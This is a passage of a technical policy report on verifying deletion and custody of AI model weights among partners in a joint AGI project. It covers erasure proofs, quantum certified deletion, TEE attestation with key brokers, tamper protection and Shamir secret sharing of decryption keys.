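A dishonest partner can keep a copy of the weights and still pass any deletion test that consists of messages, however many rounds it has, if honest partners pass it. The dishonest partner copies the weights to a spare drive, unplugs the drive, and then follows the honest procedure on its remaining machines. The verifier receives the same messages as it would from an honest partner, so the dishonest partner passes just as often. A deletion certificate can therefore convince its recipient at most that the sender has deleted one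 copy, as *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out. Bartusek and Khurana (2022) conclude in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* that cryptography cannot enforce the data deletion rules of the European Union and California against a company that means to cheat.

The premise that data can be copied without detection is solid for ordinary data. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) observes that this is also why the victim of a data breach often cannot tell whether the hacker took anything. Encryption doesn't change this, because a partner can copy an encrypted file as easily as any other. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) makes the point by comparison with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has given up the contents, but someone who returns an encrypted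 file may have kept an identical one and can open it if the key ever leaks. The premise assumes that the partner can access the data, so it is weaker if the hardware never reveals plaintext weights. It also fails for quantum information.

Where a partner could keep a copy depends on what storage it controls. A state controls more drives than anyone could search. But an isolated device with a known amount of memory can hold only what fits in that memory. The same is true of a guarded building if nothing has left it since the weights arrived.

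The last premise holds because a hidden copy gives the partner extra information, which does not normally make the partner fail a test. Harder or more random questions therefore don't help. The exception is a test that needs all the space on a device, because a hidden copy stored there takes up some of it.

The argument applies only to messages. An inspector can still disprove the declaration by finding a copy, and an inspector who watches a drive being shredded has evidence about what happened to that drive.

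### Filling the memory

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) builds a test on this exception for small devices, such as sensors, that might be carrying malware. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as it has writable memory. The device stores them all and then sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit had no room for anything else, and this holds even if the device has unlimited computing power.

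An erasure proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has modified the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. A partner can defeat the test by soldering in an extra memory chip. This is why *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes erasure proofs as a limited form of deletion, available only when the verifier can bound the device's memory.

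The proof also covers only one moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as the device's entire writable memory matching the verifier's random string at some step during the test. Afterwards, the partner can connect a drive and reload the model.

Sending all the random data back is slow, so the device can instead return a short code calculated from that data and a secret key, which the verifier sends last. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) explains that this is secure only if the device can't start the calculation without the key. If it had the key from the beginning, it could process the data as it arrived and store none of it.

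### Checking a sample

Another shortcut is to check only some of the memory. In a protocol by Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks and times each reply. If a device has held back a fraction *f* of its memory, it is missing about that fraction of the blocks, so it passes *r* checks with probability

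(1 − *f*)^*r*

With 1% held back, the chance of passing 500 checks is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With 0.1% held back, it is about 61%.

The bound that Bursuc and colleagues prove is slightly weaker, because a cheating device might store the random data more efficiently than block by block. Their proof allows for a saving of roughly one bit per block. With 32-byte blocks, which contain 256 bits, that is about 0.39% of the memory. A device that holds back 1% of its memory could then have up to a 4.7% chance of passing 500 checks. With 512-byte blocks, this limit falls to about 0.7%.

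A model has a fixed size, so it takes up a smaller share of a larger cluster and the verifier needs more checks to find it. For the 500 GB version of the trillion-parameter model, the simple formula gives these figures:

| Storage under test | Share the model takes up | Checks for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 TB (one server) | 3.3% | 136 |
| 500 TB (one rack) | 0.1% | about 4,600 |
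| 50,000 TB (100 racks) | 0.001% | about 460,000 |

Even the last figure is manageable. At a thousandth of a second each, 460,000 checks take less than eight minutes.

### Why everything has to be wiped at once

A device could cheat by passing the verifier's questions to a helper that has stored the random data for it. Earlier protocols ruled this out by isolating the device, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead use the time limit, since an answer from a helper far enough away arrives too late. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and the signal must travel there and back, so a one-millisecond limit excludes any helper more than 100 km away.

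Timing checks cannot yet rule out that data are held on a nearby server. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a server needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server's memory, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds from its own. In principle a verifier could measure the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can tell two servers' memories apart. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), uses timing for the easier task of telling whether data are in a graphics chip's own memory or somewhere off the chip. They call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs.

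If inspectors wipe server A in the morning and server B in the afternoon, the partner can keep the model on B in the morning and move it to A at lunchtime. Moving the 500 GB version over a standard 400-gigabit link takes ten seconds. The inspectors therefore have to fill every connected device and keep them all full until the last check is over, or disconnect the devices from one another. If the partner has data centres in three cities, the inspectors have to do this in all three on the same day and stop anyone from carrying a drive between them.

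### What a wipe takes on current AI servers

The most detailed estimates come from *Memory Wipes* (samdorey), a post by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The firm tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and measured its speed on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. It then scaled up the results to a compute tray (a single server in a rack) of Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

Sending random data over the network would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 TB of memory and storage. Amodo instead used a method from Bursuc and colleagues in which the verifier sends only a short seed and the device generates the data itself. The device calculates a long series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones, and stores some of them. It could cheat by deleting a hash and recalculating it when the verifier asks. To make this too slow, the engineers arranged the series so that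 recovering a missing hash requires calculating at least 65,536 hashes, while Amodo's processor could calculate only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for a reply.

This protection takes a lot of computation, because the device has to calculate many hashes that it doesn't keep. Filling 130 GiB of memory as a single block would have taken 61 hours, with about 2,000 hashes calculated for every one stored. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces and filling them in parallel made the process much faster. The estimate for the working memory of a GB200 tray is 43 minutes.

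Disks are far slower. Amodo's 1 TB drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB, and filling it took over an hour and a half. At that rate, the 15 TB of disks in a GB200 tray would take more than a day to fill, although writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

These figures are provisional. The 43 minutes is an extrapolation, and Amodo had to correct earlier results that left out part of the security requirement. Cankaya also expects tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks, but cites Amodo's experiments, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

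A wipe cannot cover all of a machine's memory, because the wiping program has to stay there, along with a minimal operating system and the drivers. Amodo expects these to take up less than 1 GiB per machine, but at 1 GiB each, the unwiped memory of about 470 machines would add up to the size of the 500 GB model. Most of that space is in use, so a partner would need a much larger cluster to hide a whole model there, but the verifier should still count it. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

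The spare capacity of flash drives is a bigger problem. Manufacturers build in extra cells, commonly 7% or more of the drive's stated size, to replace worn ones, and ordinary write commands cannot reach them directly. On 15 TB of drives, 7% is about 1 TB, enough for two copies of the 4-bit model. Hiding a copy there would require modified drive software, which a state could probably produce. Cankaya lists spare flash capacity as an open question.

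A wipe would also erase the data the partner is allowed to keep. For the cluster to keep running a permitted model afterwards, someone has to store that model elsewhere during the wipe and then reload it, and the verifier has to check what is loaded.

### Quantum deletion

The impossibility argument does not apply to quantum information, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Reading an ordinary bit does not change it. A qubit, the quantum equivalent, can carry a bit in either of two encodings, called bases. Reading the qubit in the basis used to write it gives the right bit, but reading it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit.

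Broadbent and Islam use this to build an encryption scheme with a proof of deletion. Suppose the sender prepares 200 qubits with random bits, 100 in basis A and 100 in basis B, and keeps secret which are which. The bits in basis A lock the message, and those in basis B are a check. To delete the message, the recipient reads all 200 qubits in basis B and sends back the results. The sender compares the 100 check bits with its own record. If they match, the recipient must have read nearly all the qubits in basis B, which destroyed the bits that locked the message. The recipient can then no longer decrypt the message, even if it later gets the key.

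A recipient who reads everything in basis A instead keeps the locking bits, but has to guess all 100 check bits. The chance of getting them all right is 0.5^100, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A cheat who reads only three qubits in basis A would pass about 42% of the time. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) found in *Proving Erasure* that their own early protocol was vulnerable to this kind of attack on a few bits. Broadbent and Islam avoid the problem by combining the locking bits, so that knowing a few of them reveals almost nothing about the message. Bartusek and Khurana use a simpler method, locking each bit of the message with whether the sum of many random bits is odd or even. Anyone missing even one of those random bits knows nothing about the result.

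Quantum certified deletion does not help with weights on ordinary hardware. The sender has to withhold the key until the deletion certificate arrives because, as Broadbent and Islam note, a recipient with both the key and the qubits could extract the message without disturbing the qubits, and then produce a valid certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) raises the same objection to later schemes in which the recipient can decrypt. A partner that runs the model on ordinary chips has the decrypted weights in memory and can copy them.

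In theory, a quantum computer could run the model on encrypted weights and then prove that it had deleted them. Bartusek and Khurana describe a scheme for this, but it assumes that the computer follows the protocol during the calculation. Existing quantum computers are also far from able to run a trillion-parameter model.

Certified deletion could, however, suit a partner that only stores an encrypted backup and never holds the key, though the model's size is an obstacle. Standard schemes needed more qubits per bit of the message at higher levels of security, perhaps 128 at a typical level. The 500 GB model has 4 trillion bits, so it would need about 500 trillion qubits. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the requirement to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages, or just over 4 trillion for this model. The partner would have to keep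 them all undisturbed for as long as it held the backup.

Encrypting the weights in the ordinary way and storing only the 256-bit key in quantum form would take far fewer qubits, about 33,000 even at 128 qubits per bit. The partner could still keep the encrypted file, so the weights would be safe only until someone broke the ordinary encryption.

Goyal and Raizes go further with a test that leaves the data intact. A quantum server can repeatedly prove to a client with an ordinary computer that nobody has copied enough of the stored data to decrypt it later. This is close to the regular check for extra copies that partners in a joint project would want. But it, too, covers only data held in quantum form, not weights a partner has already decrypted.

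### Keys, certificates and shredders

The methods available today are more modest. If a site encrypts every copy of the weights with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once, wherever they are. This includes copies that everyone has forgotten, such as an old encrypted backup tape in a warehouse.

Key destruction achieves much less against a dishonest partner, because a key is data too. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, and an administrator could copy it onto a slip of paper. The impossibility argument therefore applies to the key as well as to the weights, unless the partner never had access to the key. Destroying the key also doesn't affect plaintext copies that someone made earlier. Bartusek and Khurana warn that anyone who keeps the encrypted file may be able to read it if the encryption is later broken.

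Commercial deletion certificates cover the erasure of a drive, which is even less than their name suggests. A sample report from BitRaser, which sells erasure software, concerns one 251 GB drive in an Apple computer, identified by its serial number. The software overwrote the drive once, checked all 490,234,752 sectors and finished in 11 minutes. The report doesn't show what was on the drive or whether anyone had copied it beforehand. It lists the method as "Clear", the lowest of three grades of erasure. According to Connolly, who writes for the erasure company Blancco, this grade removes data from the areas of a drive that ordinary commands can reach and protects against simpler recovery techniques. Those areas don't include the spare cells.

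A signed certificate still has some use in a contract. If a copy turns up later, the partner can't claim that it misunderstood its obligations, and the other partners can demand the agreed penalty. This may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it will probably do less to deter a state that wants the model for its own security.

Shredding a drive in front of inspectors gives the strongest evidence that its data is gone, because shredding destroys the spare cells too and the inspectors don't have to trust the drive's own software. If they hash the files first, they can also confirm which entry in the register they are closing. But they learn nothing about other drives, just as the WHO observers who watched the CDC destroy the six smallpox vials learned nothing about other freezers.

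| Method | What it establishes | Where a copy could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | The partner has formally committed itself to a claim | Anywhere |
| Erasure software's report | A program overwrote the reachable parts of one drive | Spare cells, other devices |
| Key destruction | Files encrypted with that key are unreadable, if no copy of the key remains | Plaintext copies, or encrypted files if someone kept the key |
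| Erasure proof | The tested devices held almost nothing but random data at one moment | The unwiped remainder, spare cells, untested devices |
| Witnessed shredding | One particular drive no longer exists | Other devices |
| Quantum certified deletion | The holder can no longer decrypt the quantum data | Anything decrypted earlier |

If a partner leaves the project but keeps its servers, a sensible procedure would combine several of these methods. The inspectors could hash the declared copies, then remove and shred the drives, which avoids both the day-long wipe and the problem of spare cells. Shutting down the servers would normally clear their working memory within minutes. An erasure proof is more useful for a cluster that has to stay in service, or when the inspectors suspect that a server isn't really off. The project could also destroy its encryption keys to deal with any forgotten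 backups.

This would give the other partners good evidence about the declared site, but it would not cover the portable drive in the safe, which left the site in April, before the inspectors arrived in June. To rule out such a copy, they would have had to control what left the building from the day the weights arrived, or make sure that the partner never had plaintext weights to copy.

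## Attestation: releasing weights only to approved hardware

Some processors can run a program while hiding its memory from the owner of the machine. If a partner's servers have such processors, the project can send the partner encrypted weights and release the key only to the processors. The partner can then use the model without ever having an unencrypted copy it could keep.

### How a processor hides weights from its owner

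On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program, including the weights of any model running there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that the operating system can't read. Intel's version encrypts a program's memory with keys the operating system never has and detects attempts to alter that memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, extends the protection to the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic, and encrypts the data travelling between them and the main processor.

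Companies usually sell this technology to protect customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the Canadian developer Cohere uses it so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see what customers send to a model. A joint project would instead use it to protect the model from the partner that hosts it.

The protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Model size is a bigger problem. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 2 TB model would need at least 25 of them, and the H100 leaves the direct links between GPUs unprotected (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links, although Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, relies on an older source and still names the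 lack of multi-GPU support as the main limitation. A server with eight Blackwell B200 chips has about 1.4 TB of GPU memory, enough for the 8-bit version of the model but not for the 16-bit one.

Training is harder to protect because it spreads the weights over thousands of chips in many servers. Ansari doesn't consider TEEs ready for that. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which deals with TEEs on main processors, also describes training a large model entirely inside one as often impractical. For now, the method suits partners that only host the finished model. A partner that helps train it will probably still handle plaintext weights.

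Published descriptions disagree on whether Nvidia's chips encrypt the weights in the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 does not and that Blackwell does. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both generations keep the weights there in plaintext and only control which programs may read them, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. *C8s* (2026) describes the whole feature as memory encryption. Either form of protection should work against a hacker who has taken over the operating system. But the difference matters if the partner is willing to take the machine apart, so a project should get a written answer from Nvidia.

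### How the key reaches the machine

Before anyone releases a key to a distant machine, they need to know what that machine is. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the hardware and software that is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that vouches for it. When a program starts inside the TEE, the hardware calculates a hash of the program, called a measurement, and signs it with that key. The release then goes as follows:

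1. The project encrypts the weights and sends the files to the partner. The key stays with a key broker, a server outside the partner's control.
2. The partner's machine starts the serving program, which answers users' requests, inside the TEE. It asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The private one never leaves the TEE.
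4. The main processor and the GPU sign reports that tie together the measurement, the challenge and the temporary public key.
5. The broker checks that the signatures come from genuine chips, that nobody has revoked their certificates, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key. This is called sealing, because only the program holding the private key can open the result. The program then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

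Each check blocks a fairly obvious way to cheat.

| What the partner tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Adding a line to the serving program that saves the weights to disk | The measurement changes and is no longer on the list |
| Sending last month's report again | The report contains an old challenge |
| Forwarding a report from somebody else's approved machine | The broker seals the key to that other machine |
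| Imitating a TEE on an ordinary server | The server has no signing key with a manufacturer's certificate |
| Using a chip with a known security flaw | The broker rejects revoked certificates |

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for this procedure. A manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key, including the approved measurements. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker both sign it. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique published by the Agentic AI Foundation, adds that a manifest can link to an OpenSSF signature, so it could fit into a register of signed weights.

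The format is a developer preview that has not reached version 1.0, and most of the evidence for it comes from OPAQUE. The company says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). If so, the procedure works on real chips when nobody is attacking them.

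The public demonstration is much more limited. It runs the broker and the serving program as a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation reports, a placeholder key and no weights. This is presumably for convenience, since a typical laptop can't produce a genuine report from a confidential GPU, and a synthetic one lets any developer test how the broker decides. When Siddique ran the demonstration, the broker released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused after he changed the measurement.

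OPAQUE also supplies a test suite with 91 checks at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), covering the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release the key, custody while the model runs, and the record of derivatives. OPAQUE's own software passes all 91. But these checks also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the verification of GPU signatures. Passing is therefore evidence that the broker's logic follows the specification, but not that any chip keeps weights hidden. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification.

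Expiring authorisation may be the most useful feature for a joint project. A running machine has to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal it must stop answering and wipe its key. If the interval is 24 hours and a partner announces on Monday that it is leaving, the other partners tell the broker to refuse renewals, and by Tuesday evening the partner should have only encrypted files. Nobody has to fill the machine's memory with random data or shred its drives. This depends on the wipe happening, and Siddique concedes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is clear.

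Key releases also leave a record on a machine that the partner doesn't control. A partner could make a copy and leave it out of the register described earlier. With a key broker, the partner can't start another protected copy without requesting a key, and the broker can log the request. TRACE, a standard for attested records of how AI systems run, may provide a common format for these logs. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026) has taken it over.

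### What a valid report proves

Three claims about an attested machine are easy to confuse: that it runs the approved software, that it cannot export the weights, and that no other machine has them.

Attestation is good evidence that a machine started with the approved software, though an attacker might later exploit a bug in the program without changing the measurement taken at startup. The evidence also depends on the manufacturer's certificates. A chipmaker could certify a signing key that doesn't belong to any real TEE, and a government might be able to force it to. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a project without the United States would be trusting them not to give the US government a way around attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification that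 relies on features built into AI chips.

Whether the machine can export the weights depends first on the approved program. Siddique warns that if the partners approve a program with an export function, the attested machine has that function too. The function needn't be deliberate, since a feature that writes memory to disk after a crash would be enough. Somebody therefore has to read the code and confirm that it produces the measurement on the list. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data. If compiling the same code always gives identical files, an auditor can calculate the measurement independently. OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its developer toolkit matched across 5,948 files.

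Even if the software is flawless, the hardware must keep the weights hidden from someone with physical access to it. A partner can still train an imitation on the model's answers, which leave the machine by design.

Attestation provides no evidence about other machines, so even a perfect log at the broker wouldn't reveal a copy on a 500 GB drive in a safe. The other partners can infer that a partner has no such copy only if the weights were encrypted before that partner first received them and every trusted execution environment (TEE) that decrypted them remained secure. Meeting these conditions is a reasonable goal for a partner that only ever hosted the finished model, but it is probably already too late for one that took part in training.

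### When the partner owns the building

Pogorelec notes that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE points to that research without claiming to have solved the problem. Ansari adds that the industry generally considers sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of TEEs. That limit is sensible in the cloud, where TEEs were designed to protect customers from hackers, from one another and from snooping administrators, and where the cloud company has physical security and a reputation to lose. In a joint project, the attacker may be the partner that controls physical access to the chips.

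An owner has as much time as it likes and can practise on identical chips bought for the purpose. It can also take servers away for repair without arousing suspicion, because AI hardware breaks often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware issues (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

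How much this matters depends on the partner. Ansari distinguishes between companies, which would mostly look for weaknesses in the software, well-funded groups, which can attempt some physical attacks, and states with semiconductor laboratories. Attestation should be a serious obstacle for a company. As for states, Ansari is reassured that nobody could attack thousands of chips one at a time.

This is reassuring for a treaty that limits computing power, but much less so for protecting weights. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing data might require compromising only one device. Suppose a partner has 10,000 AI chips and inspectors examine 30 at random, with tests that always reveal tampering. If the partner had to tamper with 1,000 chips to get around a computing limit, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If it tampered with a single chip to read the weights,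 the chance would be 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspectors would have to examine 9,500 chips.

A partner that extracted a chip's signing key could sign any report it liked, and the broker wouldn't notice. Pogorelec explains that a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the chip or from someone with the stolen key.

### Seals, guards and purpose-built hardware

The usual reply is to protect the machine as well as the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, distinguish several grades of protection. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly see that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the case. The paper reserves the word "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker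 could defeat.

Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for agreements between states, since nuclear inspections also work that way. With weights, though, the partner may have had the model for months by the time an inspector finds the broken seal, and there is no way to take it back. Still, the copy is no longer hidden, and a partner that expects to be caught may not try to make one. The random checks in the example above are the weak point, because every server needs a seal that someone inspects, including servers that leave for repair.

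Seals and round-the-clock cameras are fairly easy to adapt from nuclear safeguards, and Petrie and Aarne note that data centres typically have the cameras already. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, so they recommend combining several kinds of protection. More advanced enclosures have a mesh of fine conductors in the walls. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change and the device wipes its secrets. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American standard for such devices. No one had publicly reported breaking them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

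These products protect small security modules, and AI chips are much harder to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the wall of the enclosure. Technicians also need to get in for repairs. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms would interfere with a large cluster. If each enclosure wiped itself by mistake once every ten years, a site with 10,000 of them would have nearly three false wipes a day.

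Petrie and Aarne mention an extreme option, treating the whole data centre as the enclosure. This looks like the most practical choice for a joint project, because it needs no new hardware and the partners can agree on it in the founding treaty. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that rival states jointly secure smaller clusters of chips, though for analysing evidence and not for running a shared model. Staffing one guard position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time people once holidays are included. With guards from two partners at each of four posts, that makes 40 people, whose wages would be small compared with the billions spent on a training run. The guards would log every drive and server that leaves, and someone from another partner would accompany each repair.

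Joint guards can't do much if the host government sends soldiers. But a seizure would be done openly, and the broker could refuse the next renewal as soon as the news arrived. The risk is then that the host's engineers extract the weights from machines that are still running, which self-wiping enclosures are designed to prevent.

Ansari's survey rates how close the various measures are to use:

| Measure | Rating |
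|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Remote attestation that builds on commercial chips | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
| TEEs on AI chips as proof of what ran, at the standard regulators or treaties need | Needs research and development |
| Purpose-built verification hardware | Needs research and development |

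Baker and colleagues similarly expect that verification through AI chips, or through devices attached to them, will be possible to get around until research advances substantially. O'Gara and colleagues add that existing protections against tampering have had little testing on chips this powerful.

The best-developed plan for purpose-built hardware is Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In its strongest form, a sealed enclosure would hold an AI chip and a separate security processor, and all data entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through that processor. The processor would encrypt all outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. Its design would be public, so the partners could check it themselves and rely less on Nvidia's assurances. Some suspicion would remain because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a state that helps design or manufacture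 the hardware might build in a subtle weakness for its own later use.

They estimate that chips with this hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Changing the chip designs would take one to four years of that, and the rest is the time it takes for existing chips to become obsolete. A joint project could skip most of the wait for obsolescence, since it only has to equip its own data centres and can refuse to send weights anywhere else. Adding security hardware to existing servers would be quicker still, but an attacker might find that hardware easier to disconnect.

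Attestation doesn't protect the weights from whoever runs the key broker. The broker holds a key that opens every encrypted copy, so its operator could decrypt one without using any of the sealed machines. If one partner runs the broker, the others have to trust that partner completely, so they will probably want to divide the key among several partners.

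## Splitting a model or its key among partners

Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, would give each of the nine founding members part of the encrypted weights to guard against a US takeover. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Two-thirds of the members, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt the weights.

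MacAskill bases the plan on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s that shared all its technical information with its members. A comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that an AGI project could hand out encrypted chunks of the weights instead. MacAskill includes the clause only "if technically feasible". Splitting a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it has been feasible since 1979, but keeping control of the weights after six holders agree to use them is much harder.

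### How secret sharing works

The simplest way to divide a 256-bit key among nine founders is to cut it into nine pieces of 28 or 29 bits. But if one founder loses its piece or refuses to cooperate, the others can't open the file by combining theirs. Eight founders could also bypass the ninth by guessing its piece, because a computer can quickly try all of the possible values, which number at most about 540 million.

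*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. The nine founders would need 126 locks, and each would carry 56 keys. Shamir's solution, now called secret sharing, uses a curve instead of locks.

Take the smallest useful case, in which any two of three partners can recover a secret number. The secret is 5. The partners use arithmetic modulo 17, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. Someone picks a random slope, here 7, and draws a straight line that starts at the secret:

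f(x) = 5 + 7x (modulo 17)

Each partner's share is the remainder when its value of f is divided by 17. The first partner gets 12 because f(1) = 12, the second gets 2 because f(2) = 19, and the third gets 9 because f(3) = 26.

Suppose the first two partners want to recover the secret. From x = 1 to x = 2, the line goes from 12 to 2, a change of −10, which is 7 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 7, and the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0, is 12 − 7 = 5. The first and third partners get the same answer from 12 and 9.

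On its own, the first partner knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 12, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 11, and so on through all 17 possible secrets. Because the slope was chosen at random, they are all equally likely, and a faster computer wouldn't help the partner narrow them down.

For six of nine, the straight line becomes a curve with five random coefficients, and the 17 becomes a prime number larger than any possible key. Any six points determine the curve, but five give no information about where it starts. Each share is about as long as the key. The founders could split the weights themselves the same way, but each share would then be as large as the model, so nine shares of the 2 TB model would take 18 TB. That much storage is practical for one finished model, and splitting the weights would keep them safe even if someone later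 broke the encryption.

If a single partner picks the key and deals out the shares, it can keep the key. The founders can avoid this if each of them picks a random number and splits it into shares for all nine. Each founder then adds up the nine shares it has received. The sums are shares of a key equal to the total of the nine numbers, which nobody has seen.

### Choosing the threshold

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, held an online election and divided the decryption key among three trustees. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then changed its rule to require only two of the three parts,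 according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

The nine founders face the same choice between losing access and making collusion easy. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. MacAskill considers their existing arrangements for sharing sensitive information an advantage, but these arrangements also make the five the group most likely to pool their shares.

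| Shares needed, out of nine | Lost shares the scheme survives | Founders who can block decryption together | Other founders the Five Eyes would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Shamir calls a scheme very robust when the threshold is just over half the shares, which here would be five of nine. The Five Eyes could then unlock the weights without any other partner. MacAskill's threshold of six is better, although the five would need only one more partner.

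The clause also conflicts with the plan's voting rules, under which the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any major decision. With one equal key share per founder, any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights over American objections, while holding at most 15% of the equity between them. American negotiators would probably object to this. Giving important members more than one share, as Shamir's paper describes, would avoid the problem. If the United States held four shares, the others held one each, and decryption required nine of the twelve, the United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights, and the other eight could not decrypt them without it.

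Shamir's method also lets the founders replace their shares without changing the key, for instance when one of them leaves. In the small example, a new line 5 + 3x gives shares of 8, 11 and 14. Someone who combines the first partner's old share, 12, with the second partner's new one, 11, gets 13 instead of 5. But two old shares still give 5. With nine founders and a threshold of six, at least four founders have to destroy their old shares to make the old set useless, and they can't prove to each other that they have done so.

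### What happens after six founders agree

If six founders vote to deploy the model, they send their shares to the data centres, which rebuild the key and decrypt the weights. A host that can read its own machines' memory can then write a plaintext copy to a disk, and the threshold and the remaining shares have no effect on that copy.

Shamir's example was a company that signs cheques. Three executives insert their cards into a machine, which briefly rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Between cheques the machine contains nothing secret, so it needs no protection against inspection. A model that serves the public, by contrast, must keep its weights in memory all day, as it must throughout training.

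The US government, which the clause was meant to restrain, would have the most opportunity to make such a copy, since half the machines would be on its territory. MacAskill's plan includes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. These could stop the project's data centres, but they wouldn't delete a file that an engineer had already copied elsewhere. The United States has plenty of other chips that could run the copy.

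On its own, a split key mostly protects weights that nobody is using, such as archived checkpoints, backups, and a finished model that the founders have not yet agreed to deploy. To protect weights in use, the founders could send their shares only to attested hardware. Each founder would run its own key broker and check the machine independently, and the shares would be combined only inside the chip. The founders would not have to trust any single broker with the whole key, but the scheme would be no stronger than the chip's defences against the owner of the building that houses it.

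### Running a model without rebuilding the secret

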